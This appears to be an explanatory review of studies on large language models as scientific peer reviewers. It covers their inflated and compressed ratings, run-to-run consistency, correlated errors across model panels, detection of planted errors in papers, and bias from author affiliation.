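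The models' average error was between 4.5 and 6.2 points on papers that human reviewers had rated 3 or lower, but between 0.55 and 1.02 on papers rated 7 or higher. As with GPT-5-mini's ratings of ICLR 2023 papers, a reviewer that gave nearly every paper the same high rating would produce a similar pattern, so the smaller errors don't show that the models recognized strong papers.

Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract helped surprisingly little. Qwen3-32B's average error fell from 2.73 points to 2.48, but Llama's rose from 2.84 to 3.38. The models reported more confidence with the full text, whether or not their ratings were accurate.

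The correlation may be low partly because Akella and colleagues pooled papers from many conferences and years, and a 6 at one conference need not mean the same as a 6 at another. They also asked the models for a rating from 1 to 10 without explaining what the numbers meant or naming the conference, so the models could not adjust to a conference's standards.

### Low ratings from older models

*Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. Three small models mostly rated papers at or below the human average. The study used 400 papers, with 25 accepted and 25 rejected from each conference, ICLR and NeurIPS, in each year from 2021 to 2024. All three models were older than most of those in the 2026 studies.

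| Reviewer | ICLR: mean | ICLR: standard deviation | NeurIPS: mean | NeurIPS: standard deviation | Conference years in which ratings separated accepted from rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 5.70 | 1.33 | 5.42 | 0.97 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.53 | 0.83 | 5.50 | 0.83 | 2 of 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.38 | 0.87 | 4.87 | 1.17 | 5 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 | 1.11 | 4.88 | 1.01 | 2 of 8 |

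GPT-4o mini's average rating was within 0.2 points of the human average at both conferences, but its ratings separated accepted from rejected papers in only two of the eight conference years. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average was 1.3 points below the human average at ICLR, but its ratings separated the two groups in five of the eight years. The model with the smallest rating gap therefore seemed worse at telling papers apart.

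Across the three models, 15 of the 24 comparisons (62.5%) showed no significant difference between the ratings of accepted and rejected papers. With 25 papers in each group, a test can easily miss a moderate difference, so these 15 results don't show that the models' ratings were no better than chance. The human ratings differed significantly in every comparison, but they had also influenced the decisions.

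Bonifazi and colleagues conclude that LLM ratings cluster more tightly than human ones. That was clearly true at ICLR, but at NeurIPS the ratings from both Gemini models had a slightly larger standard deviation than the averaged human ratings. Averages of several reviewers' ratings vary less than single ratings do, so comparing one model's ratings with human averages can hide tighter clustering.

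The instructions may explain why these models were stricter than the open-weight ones. Bonifazi and colleagues told them to act as rigorous reviewers for a top conference and to match the conference's acceptance rate approximately. In their study, GPT-4o mini never gave a rating above 7. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, the same model gave 72% of the sampled NeurIPS 2022 papers an 8 or higher, using a prompt that didn't assign it such a role in this comparison. The two studies sampled different papers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

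### What a prompt can change

Qin and colleagues tested prompts more systematically by giving DeepSeek-V3.2 the same 7,083 papers with ten different sets of instructions. The table shows five of those sets. Rank correlation measures how similarly the model and the human reviewers order the papers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Instructions to DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rating gap | Average error in either direction | Rank correlation |
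|---|---|---|---|
| Review form and basic criteria | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Neutral reviewer | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Skeptical reviewer | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Area chair guidance | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Past scores and an order to lower the rating | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

The area chair guidance told the model to be selective and to choose the lower of two ratings when undecided. This removed most of the offset but hardly changed the order of the papers. The last prompt in the table supplied typical scores from past conferences and told the model to form a preliminary rating, then usually lower it by about a point. With this prompt, the model's average rating almost matched the human average, but it ordered the papers worse than with any of the other nine prompts.

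The area chair guidance brought DeepSeek's ratings closer to the human averages, but subtracting about 1.3 points from every rating it gave with the basic prompt would have worked just as well. The differences between DeepSeek's ratings and the human averages stayed about as scattered, with a standard deviation of 1.157 points with the basic prompt and 1.153 with the guidance.

Akella and colleagues had similar results when they explained the rating scale in the prompt for two of their models. They described ratings of 4 and 5 as below average and told the models that only about 5% of papers deserved an 8 or higher. The average error fell from 1.88 points to 1.13 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2.78 to 1.85 for Qwen3-Next-80B. They also let the models reason for longer, so the new prompt may not explain all of the improvement. The models' ratings were still compressed into a narrow range, and the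 models did not agree any more closely with the human reviewers about which papers were better.

A paper's text contains more information about its human ratings than DeepSeek used. Qin and colleagues used SciBERT, a much smaller language model for scientific text, to build a predictor, which they trained on the human ratings of other papers from the same conference. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.607 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.423 for DeepSeek with its best prompt. The predictor may have learned which topics were popular at ICLR that year rather than how to recognize good research. But its higher correlation shows that disagreement among the human reviewers isn't the only reason DeepSeek's correlation was weak.

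### Newer models

Newer models don't always give lower ratings. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both from 2026, were among the lenient models in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash was strict in Bonifazi and colleagues' study. A model's developer seems to matter more than its age, since the Gemini, Llama and Qwen models in the benchmark were generally lenient and the GPT-5.4 models were not. But the prompt can override the developer's effect, as the strict ratings from the older Gemini models show.

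There is better evidence of progress in how models rank papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5's ratings of 50 ICLR 2026 papers correlated at 0.62 with the average human ratings. Because the sample was small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, but even 0.4 is well above the 0.15 for Akella and colleagues' models. GPT-5 still rated papers 2.5 points too high on average, though a venue could correct most of this by subtracting a fixed amount from each rating.

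Model age can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL are also from 2025, and their ratings of the same 50 papers had correlations of −0.01 and 0.13 with the human ratings. Subtracting an offset from those ratings would not make them more useful to an editor.

### Whether the models had seen the papers

A model that saw a paper's reviews or decision in training could match human ratings more closely than it would on a new submission. Most of the papers in these comparisons were public long before companies released the models. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the ICLR 2024 papers they used.

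*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) looked for signs that models remembered papers from training by comparing models with different training cutoffs. The models scored the contributions of accepted and rejected ICLR 2024 papers in 16 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores agreed best with the conference's decisions. Its training data ran until October 2024, well after the submission deadline, while the other models' data ended in August or October 2023. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also newer and generally stronger, so the comparison can't show whether it remembered the papers or judged them better.

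Exposure to the reviews during training is a poor explanation for overrating, though, because memorizing them should make weak work easier to recognize, as *SoundnessBench* (2026) also argues. Akella and colleagues' models could have been trained on material about the papers, which dated from 2017 to 2023, yet their ratings still agreed poorly with the human ratings.

The results from ICLR 2026 are the most trustworthy evidence that the models can tell stronger papers from weaker ones. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all had training cutoffs before the submission period, and the version of GPT-5 with a correlation of 0.62 dates from August 2025, before anyone had reviewed the papers. Some authors may have posted early drafts online before then, but the models could not have learned the ratings or decisions. *SoundnessBench* used ICLR 2026 papers for the same reason and describes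 the risk of exposure as reduced, not eliminated.

Exposure may also explain one of the more favorable findings about LLM ratings. In a subset of Akella and colleagues' papers, gpt-oss-120b's ratings correlated at 0.21 with the number of citations after five years, compared with 0.14 for the human ratings. Many of these papers were already well known when OpenAI trained the model, while the reviewers judged them before anyone had cited them. However, its ratings may also reflect strengths that the reviewers missed.

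## Repeated reviews and panels of models

Most of the comparisons so far used a single rating per paper from each model. Before relying on such a rating, an editor needs to know whether the model would give the same one again. Asking several models protects against errors only if they make different errors.

### Whether a model repeats its rating

An LLM usually picks each next word partly at random, so its reviews of the same paper differ in wording and sometimes in rating. In October 2026 Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland published a large test of this. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the team had models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The steadiest model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave 56.5% of the papers the same rating all ten times. For two other OpenAI models,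 GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the share was in the low thirties. Most changes were small, with all ten ratings staying within one point for 91.5% to 100% of the papers, depending on the model.

The article's title is misleading, since 56.5% is the share of papers whose rating did not drift. Ten identical ratings is also a strict test, and an editor who ran GPT-6-Sol only twice would probably get the same rating for something like 80% to 90% of papers. If a model always chose between two neighboring ratings and gave the likelier one 94.5% of the time, any two of its reviews would agree 90% of the time, but only about 57% of papers would get ten identical ratings. If it instead gave the same rating every time on 56% of papers and chose between two ratings with equal odds on the rest, any two reviews would agree about 78% of the time.

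Two other studies measured how much a model's ratings change when it reviews the same paper again. *Style over Substance?* had each of its models review ten papers ten times each. Repeated ratings of a paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), ratings from two reviews of a paper by the same model differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.81 points, depending on the model.

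Older models could be much less consistent. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.417 for repeated ratings by GPT-4o mini, which means that differences between papers accounted for about 42% of the variation in single ratings and the rest was noise. The correlation for single ratings by different human reviewers of ICLR 2025 papers was 0.327, so GPT-4o mini's repeated ratings agreed only slightly more than ratings by different people. This comparison is rough, because the human figure covers 8,655 submissions and the study's test set had only 232.

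None of these studies had people review the same paper ten times from scratch, so there is no human figure to compare with the 56.5%. Disagreement between two people reflects their differences of opinion as well as each person's inconsistency. A model that agrees with itself more often than two people agree with each other may therefore be no more consistent than one careful person.

### When a one-point change matters

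Suppose a conference accepts every paper rated 6 or higher. A one-point change between runs then alters the decision only if it is between 5 and 6. A paper rated 3 in one run and 4 in the next is rejected both times. Voss treats even a change from 6 to 7 as a basic failure in a reviewer, but this conference would accept the paper either way.

The damage depends on how many papers are close to the cut-off, and score compression can put most of them there. As a tough evaluator, GPT-5-mini gave 73% of the papers in Zhu and colleagues' study a 6, just above the threshold, so a one-point drop could have reversed the verdict on any of them. If a conference has a fixed number of places, compressed ratings often put the cut-off in the middle of a large group of tied papers, and chance then decides which of them get in.

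A model can answer individual grading questions consistently and still give inconsistent overall grades, depending on which answers change. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each graded AI agents' research on open scientific problems, four times per submission. Their answers to many small questions determined each overall grade. Claude was slightly more consistent on the small questions, at 94.9% compared with 89.7% on one set and 92.7% compared with 87.6% on another. But it gave the same overall grade all four times to only 57.7% of submissions, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 86.5%. The answers Claude changed were more often on questions that decided whether a submission passed.

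### Repeatable and wrong

GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on some of the later decisions in that test, partly because it never passed a submission on both of the first two requirements, so every later verdict was negative.

A milder version of this occurs when a model uses very little of the scale. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), 473 of 475 LLM reviews used only two of the available ratings. With so few ratings, two reviews will often match even if the model can barely tell the papers apart. The share of identical ratings therefore means little without a measure of discrimination such as the AUROC.

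Repeating a review also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model misses that a paper's researchers trained on their test data, it may give the paper an 8 in all ten runs. Averaging the scores doesn't remove this kind of error. Suppose a model rates a paper 1.5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, but it is still about 1.5 points too high. Ten runs would cost only about 60 cents, based on the 23,652 reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, which cost about 5.8 cents each at list prices.

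A model's repeatability also holds only for the version tested. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared versions on the same papers and found that ratings changed from one version to the next. A conference that tested a model on last year's submissions would have to repeat the test after an update, even if the old version had given each paper the same rating every time.

### Eight models and two or three people

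Different models might correct the mistakes that one model keeps repeating. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The study used up to eight LLM reviewers, each from a different model family (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi), and compared the results with what people had recorded at four stages: the first reviews, the authors' replies, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

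A single model's ratings agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed best. Matching human agreement is a modest standard, because human reviewers of the same paper agree fairly little, but many older models in earlier studies would not have met it.

The combined ratings of all eight models were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models tended to be wrong about the same papers in the same direction. Their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers.

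The panel also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, even when Wei and colleagues pooled all its reviews. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) points out that an automated assessment, checked against human annotations, was used to determine which weaknesses counted as missed. The measure also does not count problems that only the models noticed. Specialists in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that such problems are often real.

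Human reviewers also miss a lot. In Liang and colleagues' study, a second human reviewer made only 35% of the comments that the first had made on an ICLR paper. The two studies matched comments differently, but a panel that finds 53% to 67% of the weaknesses raised by humans probably covers more of them than one extra human reviewer would. It is still disappointing that eight AI reviewers from eight companies together miss 33% to 47% of those weaknesses.

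Reviews at real conferences show a similar overlap. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) used a detector to flag reviews that an LLM had probably written or edited. At ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning, two flagged reviews of the same paper repeated each other's criticisms more than two unflagged ones did. A high detector score alone did not produce this difference, which is evidence against the explanation that the detector simply flags people who raise common criticisms. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper based partly on ICLR 2026 reviews, calls this excessive agreement a "hivemind effect" and reports it both within and across papers. Agreement across papers is a separate problem because criticisms repeated for every paper give an editor little information about any particular one.

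### The effective number of reviewers

A standard statistical formula, which Wei and colleagues did not use, illustrates how eight reviewers can provide about as much information as three independent ones.

Suppose k reviewers rate a paper, and each rating is the paper's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero over many papers, they all have the same variance, σ², and any two reviewers' errors have the correlation r. The variance of the panel's average error has two parts. Each of the k reviewers contributes σ², and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes rσ². Averaging divides the total by k², which gives

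variance of the panel's error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If n reviewers had independent errors, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.25, n is 8 / 2.75, or 2.9.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 8 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Upper limit |
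|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

A panel is equivalent to at most 1/r independent reviewers, where r is the correlation between its reviewers' errors, because adding reviewers doesn't remove the error they share. At a correlation of 0.25, going from eight models to 20 adds the equivalent of about half an independent reviewer.

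The formula can also be used to calculate the correlation between models' errors from the number of independent reviewers a panel is worth. For a panel of eight, the correlation is 0.33 if the panel is worth 2.4 reviewers and 0.24 if it is worth 3.0. This assumes that one model's errors are about as large as one person's, which fits the finding that single models agreed with humans as well as other humans did. It also assumes that people's errors are independent, which is only roughly true, so these correlations are only a guide to the models' actual errors, not an estimate of them.

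With a correlation of this size, models' ratings can still differ noticeably. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the rank correlation between two models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, and the models' average ratings differed widely in severity. Averaging a panel's ratings would mostly cancel such differences but would not remove the errors that the models share. An editor might overlook these shared errors because the disagreement makes the models seem independent.

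By the same calculation, repeated runs of one model are a poor substitute for a panel. Suppose a model's stable errors have a standard deviation of 1 point across papers, and its ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. The errors of any two runs then have a correlation of 0.8, and averaging ten runs reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent reviewers would.

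### Shared errors outside peer review

LLMs share errors on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. This avoids counting two models as similar merely because both are usually right.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
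|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Accuracy could matter more than the company. According to the study's regression for Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would share a wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models. More accurate models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are the same.

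Some of these shared errors are to be expected, because a question may have one plausible wrong answer and two obviously wrong ones, and a strong model that errs will usually choose the plausible one. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. This is still a concern for editors, because a paper can also contain a plausible but wrong argument, which several models could accept.

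The study's test on job applications is closer to rating papers. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers labeled 450 of these pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human labels had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure probably overstates how strongly the models' own errors are correlated. If the human label for an applicant is too low, two models that rate the applicant correctly will both seem too generous, and their apparent errors will match. The same caution applies when researchers treat human ratings of papers as the truth.

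Two studies calculated effective panel sizes directly, using judgments about how one sentence relates to another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLMs were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on three datasets, compared with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 for human panels. The last four LLMs together added only 0.22 votes. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points on the other two. If an editor knows which model is best, using it alone can therefore be better than taking a vote.

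*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) extended such a panel to 32 models and still found only about two effective votes when each answer was scored as right or wrong. The number rose to between 2.3 and 3.75 when the study compared the models' answers with the full spread of human opinion. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. Two models that choose the second and third labels are both wrong by majority opinion, but they differ from human opinion in different ways. The effective number of reviewers therefore depends on what counts as an error, so the number for ratings need not hold for verdicts or comments.

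Models that share errors can also misjudge the same paper at one venue after another. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly drawn LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if employers had chosen applicants independently and at random. Some of these rejections were presumably correct, because the applicants were unsuitable for the job.

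Researchers commonly submit a rejected paper to another conference. When second NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers as the first, they accepted some that the first had rejected, so inconsistency between human reviewers gives a wrongly rejected paper another chance. If every conference relied on LLMs that make similar errors, that chance would shrink, even if the conferences used different models.

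### Discussion and the area chair

Human committees are supposed to correct individual members' mistakes through discussion. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the LLM reviewers' judgments moved together through the authors' replies, the discussion and the final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings became closer to each other but no more consistent with the human ratings. Their growing agreement was therefore not a sign of growing accuracy.

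Human reviewers also move toward one another's ratings. *The Review Lottery* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR ratings in which disagreement among reviewers fell by roughly 9% to 10% after the authors replied. Besides a reviewer's own first rating, the other reviewers' ratings were among the best predictors of that reviewer's final rating. But human reviewers start with less correlated errors than LLMs do, and their discussion is more likely to bring out something that only one of them saw.

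Wei and colleagues also had nine LLMs act as area chairs. According to Newsroom America, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read LLM reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but a majority recommended rejection when they read the human reviews.

The comparison favors the human reviews because the real area chairs had read those reviews before deciding. Some of the conferences' decisions were also close, as the two NeurIPS experiments showed, so disagreeing with a decision is not always a mistake.

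The unanimity is harder to explain. If nine area chairs judged independently and each disagreed with the conference on 30% of submissions, all nine would disagree with it on about 0.002% of submissions. The nine LLMs all disagreed with it thousands of times as often. This is partly because they had all read the same reviews of each paper, but an editor would still have had no dissenting vote on those papers to prompt a closer look.

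An LLM area chair may also be poor at catching the errors of LLM reviewers. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grader.

### Attempts to make panels more independent

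Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more diverse models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's ratings.

It is hard to make reviewers both accurate and different from one another, because the easiest way to make them differ is to make them less accurate. If the errors of the eight reviewers with a correlation of 0.25 each have a variance of 1, the variance of the panel's average error is 0.34. Adding independent random noise, also with a variance of 1, to every rating lowers the correlation to 0.125 and raises the effective number of reviewers from 2.9 to 4.3. But it also makes the panel less accurate, because the variance of its average error rises to 0.47. An instruction to disagree could have this effect if the models follow it without finding anything new in the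 paper.

Choosing models from different companies also has limits, since the company mattered little in the Helm data. In another hiring simulation from the same study, employers as a group got the best applicants when each used one of five recent models from five different companies. Those models had more correlated errors than models drawn at random, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found some panels where swapping one or two models improved both accuracy and effective size, but only slightly.

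A human reviewer seems more likely than another LLM to make different errors, provided that the first LLM's review doesn't influence what that person looks for. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a working paper on how journals should share AI assessments, argues that two reviewers who see the same assessment can make the same mistakes and investigate the same parts of a manuscript. It suggests that a journal may learn more by giving the assessment to only one of them.

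## Experiments that alter the paper

When a model and a human committee disagree about a paper, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a paper in a way that should have a known effect on the verdict. For example, they can edit one sentence of a sound paper so that it describes training a model on the test data. The edited version is worse than the original, whatever a committee thought of the original, so a competent reviewer should notice the error and give a harsher verdict. If the researchers change only the author's name, the verdict should stay the same.

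A reviewer needs to pass both kinds of test, because a useless one can pass either alone. A model that gives every paper a 6 will never change its rating when a name changes, and a model that flags every sentence will catch every planted error. A detection rate for planted errors therefore means little without a false-alarm rate, which is how often the model flags something that is right.

### Short papers with one error each

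For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, such as a mathematical mistake or a conclusion that didn't follow from the data. They asked GPT-4 to check the claims with three prompts and collected three responses to each. GPT-4 found the error in seven of the 13 papers.

That figure uses a lenient standard, because a paper counted as a success if any of its nine responses identified the error. Only 45 of the 117 individual responses (38%) identified it. The best prompt gave GPT-4 the paper a few sentences at a time and worked in 19 of 39 attempts, compared with 13 of 39 for each of the others. Five of the 117 responses called a correct claim wrong. In the six papers where GPT-4 failed, the text did not include the full proof, so GPT-4 would have had to know from elsewhere that the claim was false. Eight other models of the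 time found none of the errors.

Liu and Shah also wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one was clearly better, for example because it reported an additional result. GPT-4 chose the wrong abstract in six pairs, about as many as guessing would produce. It favored positive results, misinterpreted a lower bound, and was swayed by bombastic language and the name of an algorithm. Ten pairs are too few to measure an error rate, but GPT-4 showed no sign of being able to identify the better of two papers, although it could sometimes find a specific mistake when asked to look for one.

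### Planted errors in full papers

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, used full papers to test the staged system that AAAI ran on its 2026 submissions. They started with 120 papers accepted the year before, whose source files were public. GPT-5.4 edited the files to introduce one error at a time. The researchers kept an edit only if it replaced text that was really in the paper and the edited file still produced a readable document. This gave them 783 altered papers with five kinds of error:

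- Story errors affect the problem, the gap in earlier research or the central contribution.
- Presentation errors make the paper harder to follow.
- Evaluation errors include missing baselines, missing metrics and misread data.
- Correctness errors affect the technical content, such as equations, proofs and algorithms.
- Significance errors affect the paper's novelty and its place among earlier work.

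The system ran on GPT-5 and had a separate stage for each kind of error. It could run code in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Biswas and colleagues compared the revised review with one generated from a single prompt. They also had two people inspect 35 of the planted errors.

| Kind of error | Altered papers | Found with a single prompt | Found by the staged system | Both inspectors considered it a valid error |
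|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluation | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The staged system found more errors of every kind. It also used much more computation on each paper, which may explain part of the gain. But each stage was better than the others at finding the kind of error it targeted, which suggests that the focused instructions helped too.

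The inspectors agreed that 22 of the 35 planted errors deserved a mention in a review and that nine were too minor. They disagreed about the other four. Some of the system's misses were therefore not failures. Significance errors had the lowest detection rate but were also among the least likely to deserve a mention, so the system may be better at judging significance than the 44.8% suggests.

The stage devoted to significance errors caught 53.2% of them, but the final review mentioned only 44.8%, presumably because the system dropped some when it merged the findings of all the stages.

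Biswas and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate for this test, so an editor who relied on the system would know roughly how many planted errors it catches but not how many sound passages it would criticize.

### Contradictions close to the main claim and far from it

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted only logical contradictions but graded them by how much damage each should do. For each of 257 papers from five AI conferences, one model mapped how the claims, evidence and methods supported one another. Another model then rewrote a passage to contradict the paper, first for a main claim and then for points one or more links away from it, producing 1,164 altered papers. One original paper showed that an image model could defend itself against attacks. The most serious alteration reversed this finding, while a milder one, three links away, changed only some experimental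 settings.

The researchers tested their own system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and makes three passes over a paper, outlining it, then studying it closely before writing the review. They compared it with three older systems: the one Liang and colleagues used in 2023, the reviewer from *The AI Scientist*, and AgentReview, which simulates a whole review process.

| System | Main claim | One link away | Two links | Three links | All contradictions |
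|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pass system, four reviews | 73.4% | 47.2% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 41.0% |
| Three-pass system, one review | 60.8% | 32.4% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 28.3% |
| Liang and colleagues' system with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.4% | 22.8% | 7.8% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Liang and colleagues' system with GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| *The AI Scientist*'s reviewer | 11.2% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
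| AgentReview | 14.8% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Every system was better at finding contradictions of the main claim than minor ones, which is some evidence that LLM reviewers focus more on what matters most. But the three older systems, run with the models Teo and colleagues chose, missed at least 85% of even the most serious contradictions.

Teo and colleagues conclude that both the model and the design of the system matter. But the figures for Liang and colleagues' system make the model's effect look larger than it is, because the version with GPT-4.1 read only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, while the version with Claude read the whole paper. The number of steps seems to matter less than the instructions. When the researchers combined the three passes into one prompt, the detection rate for a single review fell by only about 3.5 percentage points.

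OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had caught the contradiction. In a check on 50 reviews that had caught one, it recognized 86.8% of them, so the true detection rates are probably a little higher than the table shows. It almost never credited a review of an unaltered paper with finding a contradiction that wasn't there, which makes the detection rates more trustworthy. This check doesn't measure how often the reviews raised false alarms, because they could have contained other wrong objections.

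The best clue about false alarms comes from 38 sessions in which researchers tried the three-pass system on their own manuscripts. They agreed with 56 of the 82 criticisms they gave an opinion on (68%). Some of the criticisms they didn't accept may have been correct, since authors are not neutral judges of their own work.

The three-pass system found a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. Teo and colleagues ran the systems on 211 preprints that their authors had withdrawn with a note explaining what was wrong. The three-pass system identified the exact problem in 16.1% of them and a similar problem in 26.1%. The best results from the older systems were 9.0% and 18.5%, both higher than their 6.5% or less on all the planted contradictions. The three-pass system may have done worse on the withdrawn papers because many were long works of mathematics, and it was designed for conference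 papers. Human raters also found that about a third of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not fit smoothly into the surrounding text, so the planted ones may have been unusually easy to spot.

### Whether noticing an error lowers the rating

None of these experiments shows whether a model that notices an error also lowers its rating. Liu and Shah asked GPT-4 only to find the errors, AAAI's system was designed to give no ratings, and Teo and colleagues recorded only detections. Hamroun's test with planted flaws in published journal articles had the same limit. This gap matters because a reviewer can describe a paper's weaknesses and still recommend acceptance, as OpenAI's o1 usually did with papers that ICLR had rejected.

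The missing test would have a model rate the original and altered versions of each paper, which would take little compute. The average drop in rating would measure the error's effect. If ratings vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as they did for several recent models, a single pair of ratings is weak evidence. But with 100 papers, chance alone would rarely move the average drop by more than about 0.14 points. A flawed analysis would be a better error to plant than a contradiction, which a reader could reasonably forgive as an editing slip.

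Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) came closest to such a test in *Are We There Yet?*, where they gave three review systems running on GPT-4o the whole paper, only the title, or the title, abstract and introduction. The table shows average ratings on a ten-point scale.

| Text provided | Liang and colleagues' system | *The AI Scientist*'s reviewer | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
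| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Removing the method, the experiments and the results lowered the average rating by only 0.05 to 0.23 points. A human reviewer would have had nothing to check and could hardly have recommended acceptance. These systems apparently based their ratings mostly on the claims in the opening pages. If so, an error in the results section would barely affect the rating, even if the review mentioned it. GPT-4o is an old model and current models may behave differently, but the test is easy to repeat.

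GPT-4o also seems to have taken many of its criticisms from the limitations that authors stated in their papers. Ye and colleagues collected 500 papers with such statements and compared them with the LLM and human reviews. The LLM reviews agreed with the stated limitations 4.5 times as much as the human reviews did. Three open-weight models also repeated these limitations more than human reviewers did.

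Such comments are often correct, so they would count in a model's favor when experts rate its criticisms one at a time. But an editor learns nothing from them that the authors hadn't already admitted. The human reviewers may have noticed the same limitations and seen no need to repeat them. To test whether a model can find these limitations by itself, researchers would have to delete the authors' description of them and run the review again.

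### Changing only the author

Many journals, unlike ICLR and NeurIPS, let reviewers see the authors' names. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about the author affects the ratings nine models give, using 252 papers from ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. They gave each paper a single invented author and changed details such as the university, but not the paper itself. They compared each paper's ratings under eight highly ranked universities with its ratings under eight lower-ranked ones. The results below are for the accepted papers.

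| Model | Higher rating with the highly ranked university | Higher rating with the lower-ranked university | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
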